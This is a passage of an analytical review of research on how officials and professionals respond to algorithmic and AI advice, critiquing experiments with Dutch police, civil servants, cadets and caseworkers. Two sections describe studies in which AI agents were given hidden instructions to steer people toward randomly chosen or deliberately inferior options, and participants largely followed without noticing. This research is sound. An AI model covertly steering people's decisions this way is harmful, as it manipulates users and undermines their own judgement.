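The scandal involved discrimination by both a model and people, but these findings do not establish selective adherence. That would require comparing officials' decisions on files with the same score from different groups. The authority's finding about the model concerns which applications it sent for review, a selection no official had to accept or reject. The searches for Ghanaian and Bulgarian applicants began with tips about fraud.

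A letter to the Tweede Kamer in April 2022 acknowledged that officials had added the model's risk scores to several kinds of fraud investigation, contrary to what the government had told parliament four months earlier. Investigators may well have given a high score extra weight when they saw it beside a foreign name, but that is a guess.

The figures on victims raise a similar problem. In questions published by the Tweede Kamer, the MP Azarkan cites Statistics Netherlands' data on 10,265 affected families. Caribbean Dutch people were 32 times as likely to be victims as Dutch people without a migration background, Surinamese Dutch people 22 times, Turkish Dutch people eight times and Moroccan Dutch people six times. The nationality indicator cannot explain the two highest figures, because Caribbean Dutch people are Dutch citizens and most Surinamese Dutch people have only Dutch nationality.

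The government replied that nobody had analysed why some groups were hit harder than others. It pointed out that the model also selected people with low incomes and single people more often, and that officials had investigated childminding agencies whose owners or clients came from some of these groups. Either could produce large ethnic gaps even if officials treated every flagged file the same way. The government also found that only 4,477 of the 74,288 people selected by the model, or about 6%, were in its register of recognised victims.

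According to a December 2021 letter to the Tweede Kamer, one has to look at which applications officials checked to estimate how a high score affected a person or group. The office left out some high-scoring applications, such as those it had checked recently.

### Why did the civil servants respond differently?

Between the second and third experiments, the participants changed from citizens to civil servants, and the scandal brought down the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not test civil servants before the scandal's peak or citizens after it, so they cannot tell how much each change contributed.

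One possible explanation is that professional training taught civil servants to set prejudice aside. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt this, because earlier research has found discrimination among well-educated officials in several countries. Training may have contributed, but it does not explain why these civil servants favoured El Amrani, since training in equal treatment should close the gap between the two surnames.

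The civil servants may instead have given the answer that looked best. A government-owned research programme invited them, and some may have felt that their employer was watching despite the promise of anonymity. The survey's purpose was also fairly easy to guess, because participants saw one Moroccan surname next to two Dutch ones only weeks after a discrimination scandal. Someone who wants to avoid seeming prejudiced will tend to keep El Amrani, which would produce the gap that the researchers found.

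Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think a sincere reaction to the scandal is more plausible. In the survey, 63% of the civil servants said they knew that public bodies used algorithms, and more than half of those named the scandal as an example. Many criticised it without being asked. The researchers also cite psychological work suggesting that people can suppress racial bias when they are strongly motivated to.

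These answers show that the civil servants were thinking about the scandal, but that fits both explanations, because a discrimination scandal gives people a reason to be fair and a reason to appear fair. The results do count against one version of the sincere explanation, that civil servants had become suspicious of algorithms in particular. They favoured El Amrani by about the same margin when the score came from human consultants, so any new caution must have concerned discrimination more generally.

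It would help to compare the surname gap among civil servants who mentioned the scandal with the gap among those who did not. The article reports a similar comparison for the algorithm label but not for the surname. Even this would not be conclusive, because people who follow news about discrimination may have been less prejudiced to begin with.

If the reaction was sincere, it is still unclear whether it lasted. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call it a learning effect and acknowledge that they cannot tell from a single survey how long it persists. Repeating the survey several years later would help, since the citizens' pattern might appear among civil servants if the learning had faded, but not if it had lasted. Using a panel with no link to the government would show how much the first result depended on its sponsor, and surveying citizens in the same month would separate the effect of the job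 from the effect of the date.

Without such a repeat, a sincere reaction and a wish to look fair are both credible explanations, and many participants may have felt some of each. It would be a mistake to cite the civil servants as evidence that officials are free of stereotypes, or to cite the citizens' result as a finding about officials.

### Biased use of advice or ordinary discrimination?

The surname comparison has a more basic limitation, which affects both samples. El Amrani was always the teacher with the lowest score. Participants who trusted the score more because it matched a stereotype would let her go more often. So would participants who ignored the score completely and simply preferred not to employ a Moroccan-Dutch teacher. The first group shows selective adherence and the second shows ordinary discrimination, but their answers look the same. The measured gap combines the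 two:

gap with the lowest score = effect of the surname alone + effect of the surname on the use of the score

The same applies to the civil servants, who may have distrusted a low score for a minority teacher or may have wanted to keep her regardless of the score.

Moving the surname to the teacher with the highest score would not distinguish selective adherence from ordinary discrimination, because both predict that people would let El Amrani go more often than a Dutch-named teacher with the same score. Under selective adherence, they would do so because they discounted her favourable score.

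The experiment lacks a group that sees the written evaluations without any scores, with the same teacher named El Amrani for half of the group and given a Dutch name for the other half. If this group let El Amrani go 3.7 percentage points more often than the Dutch-named teacher, the low score would have added nothing to the citizens' gap, which would all be ordinary discrimination. If the surname made no difference without scores, the whole gap would come from how people used the score. If the gap without scores were two points, selective adherence would account for the remaining 1.7.

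Few people may want to dismiss a well-evaluated teacher when no low score counts against her, and any gap would then have to be small. The researchers could reduce this problem by giving all three teachers similar evaluations.

Such an experiment would also have to be large. Suppose that the surname raises dismissals from 8.6% to 12.3% when people see the low score, and has no effect on an 8.6% rate when they do not. Detecting that difference with 80% probability in a two-sided test would take nearly 8,000 participants, about ten times as many as the citizen experiment analysed. Samples of civil servants are rarely that big. Asking each participant to decide several cases would reduce the number needed, but make the purpose easier to guess.

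The distinction matters to an agency deciding whether to introduce scores. If staff discriminate just as much without a score, the problem lies with them, and withdrawing the software would not help El Amrani. If the score leads staff to discriminate when they otherwise would not, the software adds to the harm, even when its scores are equally accurate for every group.

In experiments that Ben Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019, lay people read details of arrests in the United States and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend. Some also saw an algorithm's risk assessment, while others saw no advice. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants followed the assessment more when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. Green and Chen called this pattern "disparate interactions". It was one reason Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected to find selective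 adherence in the Netherlands, along with court records from Kentucky.

Green and Chen compared predictions made with and without the assessment. A general tendency to rate Black defendants as more dangerous should affect both groups of participants, so the comparison can account for it. This makes their design better suited than the Dutch one to detecting bias in the use of advice. However, it did not include a human adviser for comparison, and its participants, like the Dutch citizens, were not officials who make such decisions.

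## Do officials follow advice more when it fits their professional judgement?

Police officers in a Dutch experiment followed a computer's advice 86% of the time when it recommended the location that the researchers expected them to prefer, and 35% of the time when it recommended another location. They also trusted the advice slightly more when it recommended the expected location. The researchers concluded that officers are prone to confirmation bias. But most of the gap between 86% and 35% would have appeared even if every officer had ignored the computer, and an unbiased officer would also trust advice more when they agreed with it.

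### Two robbers in a sports car

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, tested how police officers treat AI advice that conflicts with their professional judgement, meaning what they have learned from training and street work. In May 2021, contacts in four local police departments sent a survey to about 400 officers. The final sample was 124, nearly all of them qualified for street-level police work. The researchers did not exclude inattentive respondents, because inattentive officers will use real systems too.

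Each officer read up to three vignettes about escaping suspects and chose between two places to intercept them. A fictional system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the escape routes and recommended one of the two places.

In one vignette, thieves have just blown up a cash machine. A witness saw two suspects flee west in a grey sports car, and few other police units are nearby. A map shows location A, by a motorway entrance, and location B, away from it. Officers had told the researchers in interviews that such thieves almost always escape by motorway in fast cars, so the researchers classed advice to go to A as congruent and advice to go to B as incongruent. Each officer saw one or the other at random, with or without an explanation. The explanation for A was that robbers often flee by motorway, and the explanation for B was that an officer there would stop the suspects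 from reaching the neighbouring town.

The other two vignettes worked the same way. In one, burglars on a scooter with a German number plate might take the quickest road to the border or a quiet one. In the other, a stabbing suspect was driving east, and officers could try to catch the suspect on a main road to the east or at a central point where several routes met.

After choosing a location, officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral midpoint. These are the average ratings for the 294 vignettes that included a recommendation:

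| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent advice | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Incongruent advice | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Selten and colleagues estimate that officers trusted advice 0.38 points more when it matched their professional judgement (interval 0.13 to 0.62, p = .003). Trust was 0.13 points higher with explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .328).

The article states that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought". ALGOPOL's *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment*, a summary by a research project on police algorithms, repeats the claim. The ratings contradict it. Officers trusted incongruent advice less than congruent advice, but still gave it an average trust rating of about 4.9, well above the midpoint.

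Trust was also only weakly related to whether officers followed the advice. Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of following it (p = .045), so the 0.38-point difference in trust would correspond to a difference of about two percentage points in how often officers followed the advice. Even this link may not mean that trust led officers to follow the advice, because they, like the Greek teachers, rated their trust after they had chosen.

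### What would the officers have done without advice?

Officers followed advice that fit their professional judgement in 114 of 132 vignettes (86%) and advice that did not in 56 of 162 (35%). The article does not include these figures, which come from an earlier master's thesis on the same data, Selten (2021), *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms*.

These numbers may be weaker evidence of selective adherence than they appear. As with the VioGén scores that Spanish police kept, some officers may have followed the advice only because it matched their own choice.

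The experiment also had a group that made 67 decisions without a recommendation. The published article leaves this group out on the grounds that its data could not be used to test any of the hypotheses registered in advance. The thesis includes the group, and the table below compares its choices with those of officers who received advice. The "expected" location is the one the researchers thought officers would prefer.

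| Vignette | Chose expected location, no advice | Chose expected location when advised to | Chose other location, no advice | Chose other location when advised to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 50% | 69% | 50% | 48% |
| Cash-machine robbery | 78% | 93% | 22% | 32% |
| Stabbing | 92% | 95% | 8% | 25% |
| All three | 73% | 86% | 27% | 35% |

Without advice, 73% of officers chose the expected location and 27% chose the other, a gap of 46 percentage points. With advice, officers followed congruent recommendations 52 points more often than incongruent ones. Nearly all of that 52-point difference therefore reflects what officers would have done anyway.

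Congruent advice raised the share choosing the expected location by 13 percentage points, and incongruent advice raised the share choosing the other location by 8. Selten took this as a sign of confirmation bias rather than automation bias, because only the first increase is statistically significant (p = .024, against p = .258 for the second). That inference is unsafe, because two effects can be about the same size even when only one is significant. Comparing the two increases directly gives a p-value of about .4, so there is no good evidence that congruent advice had more influence.

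Any difference comes from the burglary vignette, where officers without advice split evenly between the locations and so had no shared professional judgement for the advice to fit. In the other two vignettes, where they did have one, incongruent advice doubled the share choosing the unexpected location, from 14% to 28%. Congruent advice raised the share choosing the expected location from 86% to 94%, which left little room for a larger increase. These comparisons rest on only 43 decisions without advice, so neither increase is certain. Even so, they are weak support for the thesis's conclusion that street-level bureaucrats are not prone to automation bias.

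Treating the effect of congruent advice as confirmation bias is also odd. The researchers decided what was congruent for each vignette as a whole, without first asking each officer for their own view. A recommendation of location A cannot change the decision of an officer who was already going to A. The officers whom "congruent" advice moved must otherwise have been going to B, so the advice went against their own choice.

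Officers also did not always see the supposedly incongruent advice as incongruent. In the cash-machine vignette, officers who saw a recommendation of B rated how well it fitted their own assessment. The average was 4.5 out of 7 without an explanation and 4.2 with one, both slightly above neutral.

The comparison group is also flawed, because its members read that the system rated both locations equally likely, which may have drawn some of them away from their first choice. A cleaner comparison would not have mentioned the system's rating.

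### When is it reasonable to reject advice one disagrees with?

Like the caseworker who was right to reject a fraud flag, an officer can favour congruent advice without being biased, because agreement is evidence that both sides are right. Suppose an officer and a system each choose the correct one of two locations 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 400 cases, the results would be:

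| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 225 | 75 |
| Officer wrong | 75 | 25 |

The officer and the system agree in 250 cases, and the system is right in 225 of these (90%). They disagree in 150 cases, and the system is right in 75 (50%). An officer who understood this perfectly would trust the system much more when it agreed with them. When it disagreed, they could toss a coin or always keep to their own choice without being right any less often.

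Now suppose the system is right 85% of the time and the officer still 75%. The system is right in 94% of the cases where they agree and 65% of those where they disagree. The officer should still trust the system more when they agree, but should follow it even when they disagree. An officer who always keeps to their own choice will be right in 300 of 400 cases, instead of the 340 they would get right by following the system.

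In both examples, we would therefore expect a sensible officer to trust advice less when it conflicts with their own judgement. Whether it is also sensible to reject the advice depends on whether the officer or the advice is more accurate.

The Dutch officers may have rejected the system's advice too often. The researchers told them that, in tests, the system had usually predicted escape routes better than a human, and asked them to take its advice seriously. In the cash-machine vignette, officers without advice were on average only 54% sure that the suspects had gone the way they chose. An officer who is that unsure, and who believes that the system usually does better than people, should generally follow its advice.

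But the researchers gave no accuracy rate, and an experienced officer might reasonably doubt that a comparison with "a human" applied to them. The suspects could also have taken a third route. An officer who thought there was a 54% chance of the motorway and only a 10% chance of the other location would need very reliable advice to change their mind.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review cites research in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, apparently by using information the algorithm did not have. For these judges, following advice only when they agree with it could be the best policy.

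The examples assume that officers and the system make independent mistakes. If both predict that a robber will take the motorway because police have mostly caught robbers there, they will tend to be wrong in the same cases, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers who weigh advice against their own knowledge can catch some of a system's mistakes but will miss those that match their own biases. They also conclude that a carefully debiased system may fail to persuade a biased officer. In the first example, an officer who always kept to their own choice would correct 75 of the system's 100 errors. But they would also reject 75 correct recommendations and let through the 25 errors they shared, so they would be right no more often than the system alone.

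The experiment cannot show what this balance would be for real police officers because, as in the teacher-contract experiments, the task had no right answer. It therefore does not justify the inference in Selten's thesis that officers will in many cases be able to correct bad advice.

### What evidence would show confirmation bias?

Researchers would need to record each officer's choice and confidence before and after the advice. They would also need many cases with known answers to measure how accurate the officer and the system were and how often both made the same mistakes.

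With such data, researchers could distinguish confirmation bias from ordinary stubbornness. Suppose an officer is 75% sure of a location and is right 75% of the time when this confident. Advice from an equally accurate and independent system should raise the officer's confidence to 90% if it agrees and lower it to 50% if it disagrees. Agreement triples the odds that the officer is right, from 3:1 to 9:1, and disagreement divides them by three, to 1:1.

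An officer who moved to 80% after agreement and 69% after disagreement would be giving the advice too little weight, equally in both cases, which could reflect stubbornness or algorithm aversion. An officer who moved to 90% after agreement but only to 70% after disagreement would show confirmation bias, because they would be giving the advice its full weight only when it matched their own judgement.

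Selten and colleagues did not include a human adviser either, so they could not measure a source effect.

Asking officials for their reasons does not show whether they follow advice more when it fits their judgement. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they explained disagreements with a score by citing the algorithm's overemphasis on historical data and its lack of contextual knowledge. Both can be good reasons to reject a score, but caseworkers might also give them to defend a view they had no intention of changing.

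A few newer experiments record people's judgement before giving advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, participants identified an aircraft, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and then confirmed or revised their answer. The researchers knew whether each answer and each recommendation was correct. Five practice trials also measured each person's unaided accuracy. This is close to the ideal design, although classifying aircraft is very different from the ordinary work of a caseworker or police officer.

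### Can explanations help officials judge advice?

An explanation might help an officer see whether surprising advice rests on something they had overlooked or on a mistake. In the Dutch police experiment, explanations made almost no difference to how often officers followed advice. Officers followed advice that conflicted with their professional judgement 36% of the time without an explanation and 33% with one. For advice that fit their judgement, the figures were 86% and 87%.

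The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect of explanations. Selten calculated that it had a reasonable chance of detecting an effect only if explanations changed the decisions of at least 15% of officers. The interval for their effect on trust runs from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.40, and a rise of 0.40 would be about as large as the estimated effect of congruence. The article's claim that prior knowledge matters "far more" than explanations is therefore too strong.

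Each explanation was also only one sentence long and gave a reason that any officer could have thought of. In the burglary vignette, the system gave reasons for both the location it recommended and the one it did not, so an officer who saw surprising advice also read an argument for their own preference. A real system might instead tell the officer something new, such as that the last five suspects in similar cases had taken the quiet road.

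Explanations have had more effect on the public. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that explanations of any form increased citizens' trust in a police algorithm's recommendations. They suggest that people may respond to the effort of explaining, regardless of the explanation's content. An officer who reacted the same way would also trust wrong advice more.

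Overseers need to be able to tell good advice from bad. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, call this appropriate reliance, which means neither stubbornly rejecting recommendations nor complacently accepting them.

Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested whether explanations help with this. Their participants were 12 officers who had retired from the Dutch police within the previous five years and 180 lay people recruited online. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose an area for police to patrol. They then saw an AI system's choice and made a final decision. Depending on their group, they were given no explanation of the system's choice, or one in text, graphics or both.

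No type of explanation improved any of the study's measures of appropriate trust in either sample. The retired officers who saw text and graphics together reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other retired officers. But the 12 officers were divided among four groups, about three in each, so one unusually trusting officer could account for much of the difference. Among the lay participants, the type of explanation had no significant effect on trust (p = .479), although they found graphics, with or without text, more useful than no explanation.

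The researchers had decided in advance which area was correct in each round, making the system right in four rounds and the notes right in five. The retired officers chose correctly in four rounds on average and the lay participants in three. The officers would have done as well by accepting every recommendation, and slightly better by always following the notes.

Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that the retired officers used the system to confirm what they already thought. Half of the officers wrote that they reasoned on their own before looking at the recommendation, but the procedure required everyone to do that. The article does not report how often participants switched to the system's choice when it was right and when it was wrong, which would be much better evidence.

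The lay participants' comments suggest a different problem. Twelve wrote that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the system's answer because checking it was too much effort.

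## Do experience and more capable AI increase deference?

Nobody has shown that officials defer more as they get used to a reliable system. People with moderate knowledge of AI changed their answers on AI advice slightly more often than people who knew almost nothing about it. But American military cadets, who knew even more about AI, followed wrong advice less often than the public did. Professional analysts working with a language-model agent chose the option it favoured in 86% of their decisions, but they were not officials, and the agent never steered them towards a wrong answer.

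Alon-Barkat and Busuioc predicted that deference could grow with repeated use of reliable systems. This could be reasonable, since an official who has learned that a system is right 95% of the time should follow it more readily than a colleague who has never seen it work. Experience leads to automation bias only if the official also gets worse at noticing the system's errors, so a proper test would measure responses to right and wrong advice separately, at several points in time.

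A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?*, offers some support for the prediction. It found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Good performance may therefore make people less watchful, although this evidence is about a system's reliability, not how long people have used it.

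### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) examined whether people's existing knowledge of AI affects how much they defer to it. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures with feedback and then classified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the features hidden.

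After most answers, participants saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had gone through "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. There were two possible answers and about half of the advice was wrong, so the advice must have contradicted the participant about half of the time. If participants hardly ever switched when the adviser agreed with them, they accepted contrary advice nearly half of the time. They switched most often for the human when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing.

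Horowitz and Kahn also gave each person an AI background score between 0 and 1, based on a short quiz, how much the person had heard about AI, and whether they had programmed or knowingly used an AI application. They expected novices to distrust AI, people with a little knowledge to overrate it, and well-informed people to know when to check it. Their model fits this pattern, with the estimated chance of switching after AI advice rising from 20% for people with the lowest background to a peak of 25%, then falling to 16% for those with the highest.

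The fall at high scores is less certain than those figures suggest. The published coefficients give 16% only for a score of 1, and nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9. At 0.9, the coefficients give about 19%, which is close to the curve's starting value. About three-quarters of participants scored below 0.32, so the upper part of the curve depends on relatively few people.

Switching to correct advice fixes a mistake, so more switching does not necessarily mean more automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn's appendix separates switches that corrected an error from those that introduced one. Among people who had done badly during practice, corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% of these switches as AI background increased. Knowing about AI may have helped these people judge when to follow the advice.

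These are all correlations, because the researchers could not randomly assign knowledge of AI. The Dutch prediction is about relying on the same decision aid every working day, which is very different from having used an AI application.

### Are West Point cadets harder to mislead?

In May 2025 Horowitz, Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets, who will become US Army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 participants from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

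The researchers looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. Across all these rounds, including those with correct advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 20 of 516 (3.9%) and members of the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice accuracy, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time (interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%).

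The true gap in resistance may be wider. Wrong advice can only spoil an answer that was right to begin with, and the cadets probably had more right answers. They had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. If both groups were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong advice made the cadets abandon about 11% of their correct answers and the public about 35%.

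But 52% is barely better than chance, so many members of the public were probably guessing, and they had little reason to keep their answer when a trained adviser disagreed. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they were better at recognising aircraft, whatever they thought of AI. Adjusting for practice accuracy only partly deals with this, because five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill.

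Cadets were about as willing to switch for a human analyst as for an AI. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young public sample hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, and it is the study's best evidence that the cadets were judging the adviser's quality and were not simply stubborn.

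The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion is unreliable because only about half of the advice was correct, so 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes rounds in which someone had already given the right answer and kept it after seeing that the AI agreed.

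### The three years between the surveys

The public answered before ChatGPT made language models widely familiar, and the cadets answered two and a half years after it. The researchers defend the comparison by arguing that identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person still knew little about AI in 2025. They acknowledge that the cadets' higher AI background scores (an average of 0.41, compared with the public's 0.25) partly reflect the spread of AI tools between the surveys.

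The dates could bias the result in either direction. In the 2022 survey, the raw switching rates peaked at a background score of about 0.2, but the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42. Three more years of exposure would have made the young public sample switch less often if the true peak is near 0.2, but more often if it is near 0.42.

The fitted curve also weakens the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. Their average score is near the curve's peak, where people should be most willing to switch, yet they switched much less than the public. This comparison is rough because the two studies calculate the score slightly differently. AI background also did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for which sample a person was in.

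West Point teaches cadets to work with AI and to make decisions under pressure, and the researchers think this training helped. It may have, but the cadets differed from the public sample in many other ways. All the cadets attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. The cadets had volunteered through a course that offered a small amount of credit, and they knew they might one day use such systems in combat. Surveying young civilians in 2025 would have removed the problem of different survey dates, and testing cadets before and after their AI training would have shown more about its effect.

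### An agent with a hidden preference

The advisers in the aircraft task gave only a verdict. A language model can also argue for its recommendation, answer objections and do the work that follows. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to such an agent still make the decisions that matter.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a randomized trial with 50 professionals trained to estimate causes and effects from data. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs code. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommend expanding or ending the programme.

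*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices that participants faced in the analysis, each between defensible options. They chose whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more, which farms to include, and which of two statistical methods to use to compare them. The final recommendation was a fifth decision.

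For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The participants did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for its side, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical choices, participants went with the agent's side 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which side the agent took, so the figure would have been about 50% if the agent had no influence. Participants chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. In the Dutch police experiment, much of the apparent agreement with the computer came from officers who would have chosen the same location anyway. Agreement of that kind can't explain the 72-point gap, because the agent's side was random.

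Participants who had already taken a side were also 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other side. This is evidence against the idea that professionals follow AI only when it agrees with them, at least for choices on which they have no strong view.

The agent's preference had a smaller measured effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, which could be chance (p = .069). But it could also influence the recommendation indirectly, through the earlier decisions. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations from only the sides the agent had favoured, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis in advance. They also registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick noted, but an effect as large as 72 points is unlikely to depend on that.

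When participants justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Some may have been persuaded and made the argument their own. But someone reading their explanations usually couldn't have known that a different coin flip would probably have led to a different analysis.

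The trial cannot show how often officials would accept a mistake. Its participants were data analysts, and both options were always defensible, so following the agent was never an error. A busy professional who sees little difference between two methods may reasonably take the one that comes with a good argument. The trial also had no human adviser, so we don't know whether a persuasive colleague would have been as influential.

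### Why did the analysts follow advice so much more often?

| Participants | Form of the advice | Evidence against it | How often they followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch citizens choosing a teacher to let go | A score from 1 to 10 | A written evaluation beside the score | About 11% |
| West Point cadets, when AI advice was wrong | A recommended answer | Visible features of the aircraft | 8% |
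| Young members of the public, when AI advice was wrong | A recommended answer | Visible features of the aircraft | 18% |
| Professional analysts | Arguments from an agent that also did the analysis | None that settled the matter | 86% |

The table does not measure how deference has risen with AI's abilities, because the studies also differ in other ways. The most important difference is probably the evidence participants had. To follow the score, the Dutch participants had to ignore an unfavourable written evaluation of another teacher, while the analysts had nothing comparable to ignore. Even weak advice can decide the outcome when the alternatives seem equally good.

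The effort of disagreeing may matter too. A Dutch participant could reject a score with one click, whereas an analyst who disagreed with the agent had to say so and have it redo part of the work. The agent could also give reasons, and an hour of useful help with the code may have made its opinions more credible. Each choice became the basis for the next, so reversing one would have taken more work as the hour went on.

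An experiment could separate these explanations by giving officials the same file and the same wrong recommendation in different forms: as a bare score, with a written argument, or in conversation with an agent that also prepares the decision. Telling half of the participants that each version came from a human would measure the effect of the recommendation's source. Researchers would also need to compare a weaker and a stronger model to find out whether capability matters, because the stronger one might produce a more convincing argument for the same mistake.

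### Can a chatbot talk people into a worse choice?

An experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues addressed one limitation of the analyst trial by including options that were worse by design. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people rated four ways of handling a financial or emotional decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after talking to an AI adviser. One option was the best, but some advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior one. The other advisers were neutral.

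The advisers with hidden instructions raised the odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, the shift was up to 38 percentage points. Most participants still called these advisers helpful, though somewhat fewer than called the neutral one helpful. People can therefore be satisfied with advice that made their decision worse. However, the participants were choosing for themselves and had no professional duty to check the advice.

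Conversation does not always have this effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. People may already have settled views about giving money away, but not about how to weight farms in a statistical analysis.

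Expertise in the task may help people resist deferring to AI, possibly more than knowledge of AI does. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use an AI agent for a data-science hiring test while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. People with more expertise more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, but they finished less of it. Such a small study is suggestive at best, but it fits the mammogram experiment, in which very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones.

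### Caseworkers with a chatbot

The language model experiments closest to government casework involve nonprofit staff who help people claim benefits. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) studied how a chatbot's suggestions affect the accuracy of these caseworkers' guidance on SNAP, the American food assistance programme. SNAP's eligibility rules are complicated, and a caseworker may also have to know the rules of a dozen other programmes.

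A generative AI chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which summarises a randomized trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that newer staff benefited most. These staff may have had more to learn, accepted more of the chatbot's suggestions, or both.

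Caseworkers' average accuracy can rise even if they catch none of the chatbot's mistakes. Suppose a caseworker would answer 50 of 100 questions correctly alone, and a chatbot answers 77 correctly. If she accepts every suggestion without checking, her accuracy rises by 54%. But she also accepts 23 wrong answers, and if her errors are unrelated to the chatbot's, she would have answered about half of those questions correctly by herself. Her clients are better off on average, but some receive wrong guidance that they would not have received without the chatbot.

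The figure of 77 is realistic for current models. Claude Opus 5, the top-ranked model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, scores 76.93% on its questions about SNAP. Vals AI considers this well below the level needed to answer such questions unsupervised.

The Los Angeles pilot also offers rare evidence of what happens as staff gain experience with a useful system. Their use of the chatbot tended to decline over time, according to Digital Government Hub. This does not fit the simple idea that people become more dependent on a system as they get used to it. But it does not refute the Dutch prediction, because caseworkers could consult a chatbot less often and still believe everything it told them.

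## How do officials use algorithmic advice in real decisions?

American judges and child welfare workers have changed some of their decisions after seeing an algorithm's score, but they have also often rejected the algorithm's advice. In one Pennsylvania county, call screeners frequently caught scores that a technical fault had made too low, but were worse at catching scores that were too high. In Kentucky, judges' responses to a new recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants with the same score, mainly because some judges followed it more than others. In a randomized trial in Wisconsin, a judge agreed with an algorithm's recommendations slightly more often when shown them, but did not make better decisions.

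### What do hypothetical cases leave out?

Most of the experiments described so far used invented cases, which lack the pressures of real work. Social workers in American child protection have only minutes to decide whether to investigate a family (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). They may rely on an algorithm's score more than a survey respondent would with one short case and no deadline.

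Real decisions also have consequences for the official. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation may take the blame if that person commits a violent crime. In some agencies, an official who wants to reject the advice needs a supervisor's approval. Both pressures encourage officials to follow the advice, although fear of a terrible mistake could also make them check it more carefully. Survey respondents may also give the answer that looks best, as the Dutch civil servants may have done.

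Researchers who study real decisions can't ethically give officials wrong scores about real children to see how they respond. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave officials wrong scores, so researchers could study the effect.

### Wrong scores on a child abuse hotline

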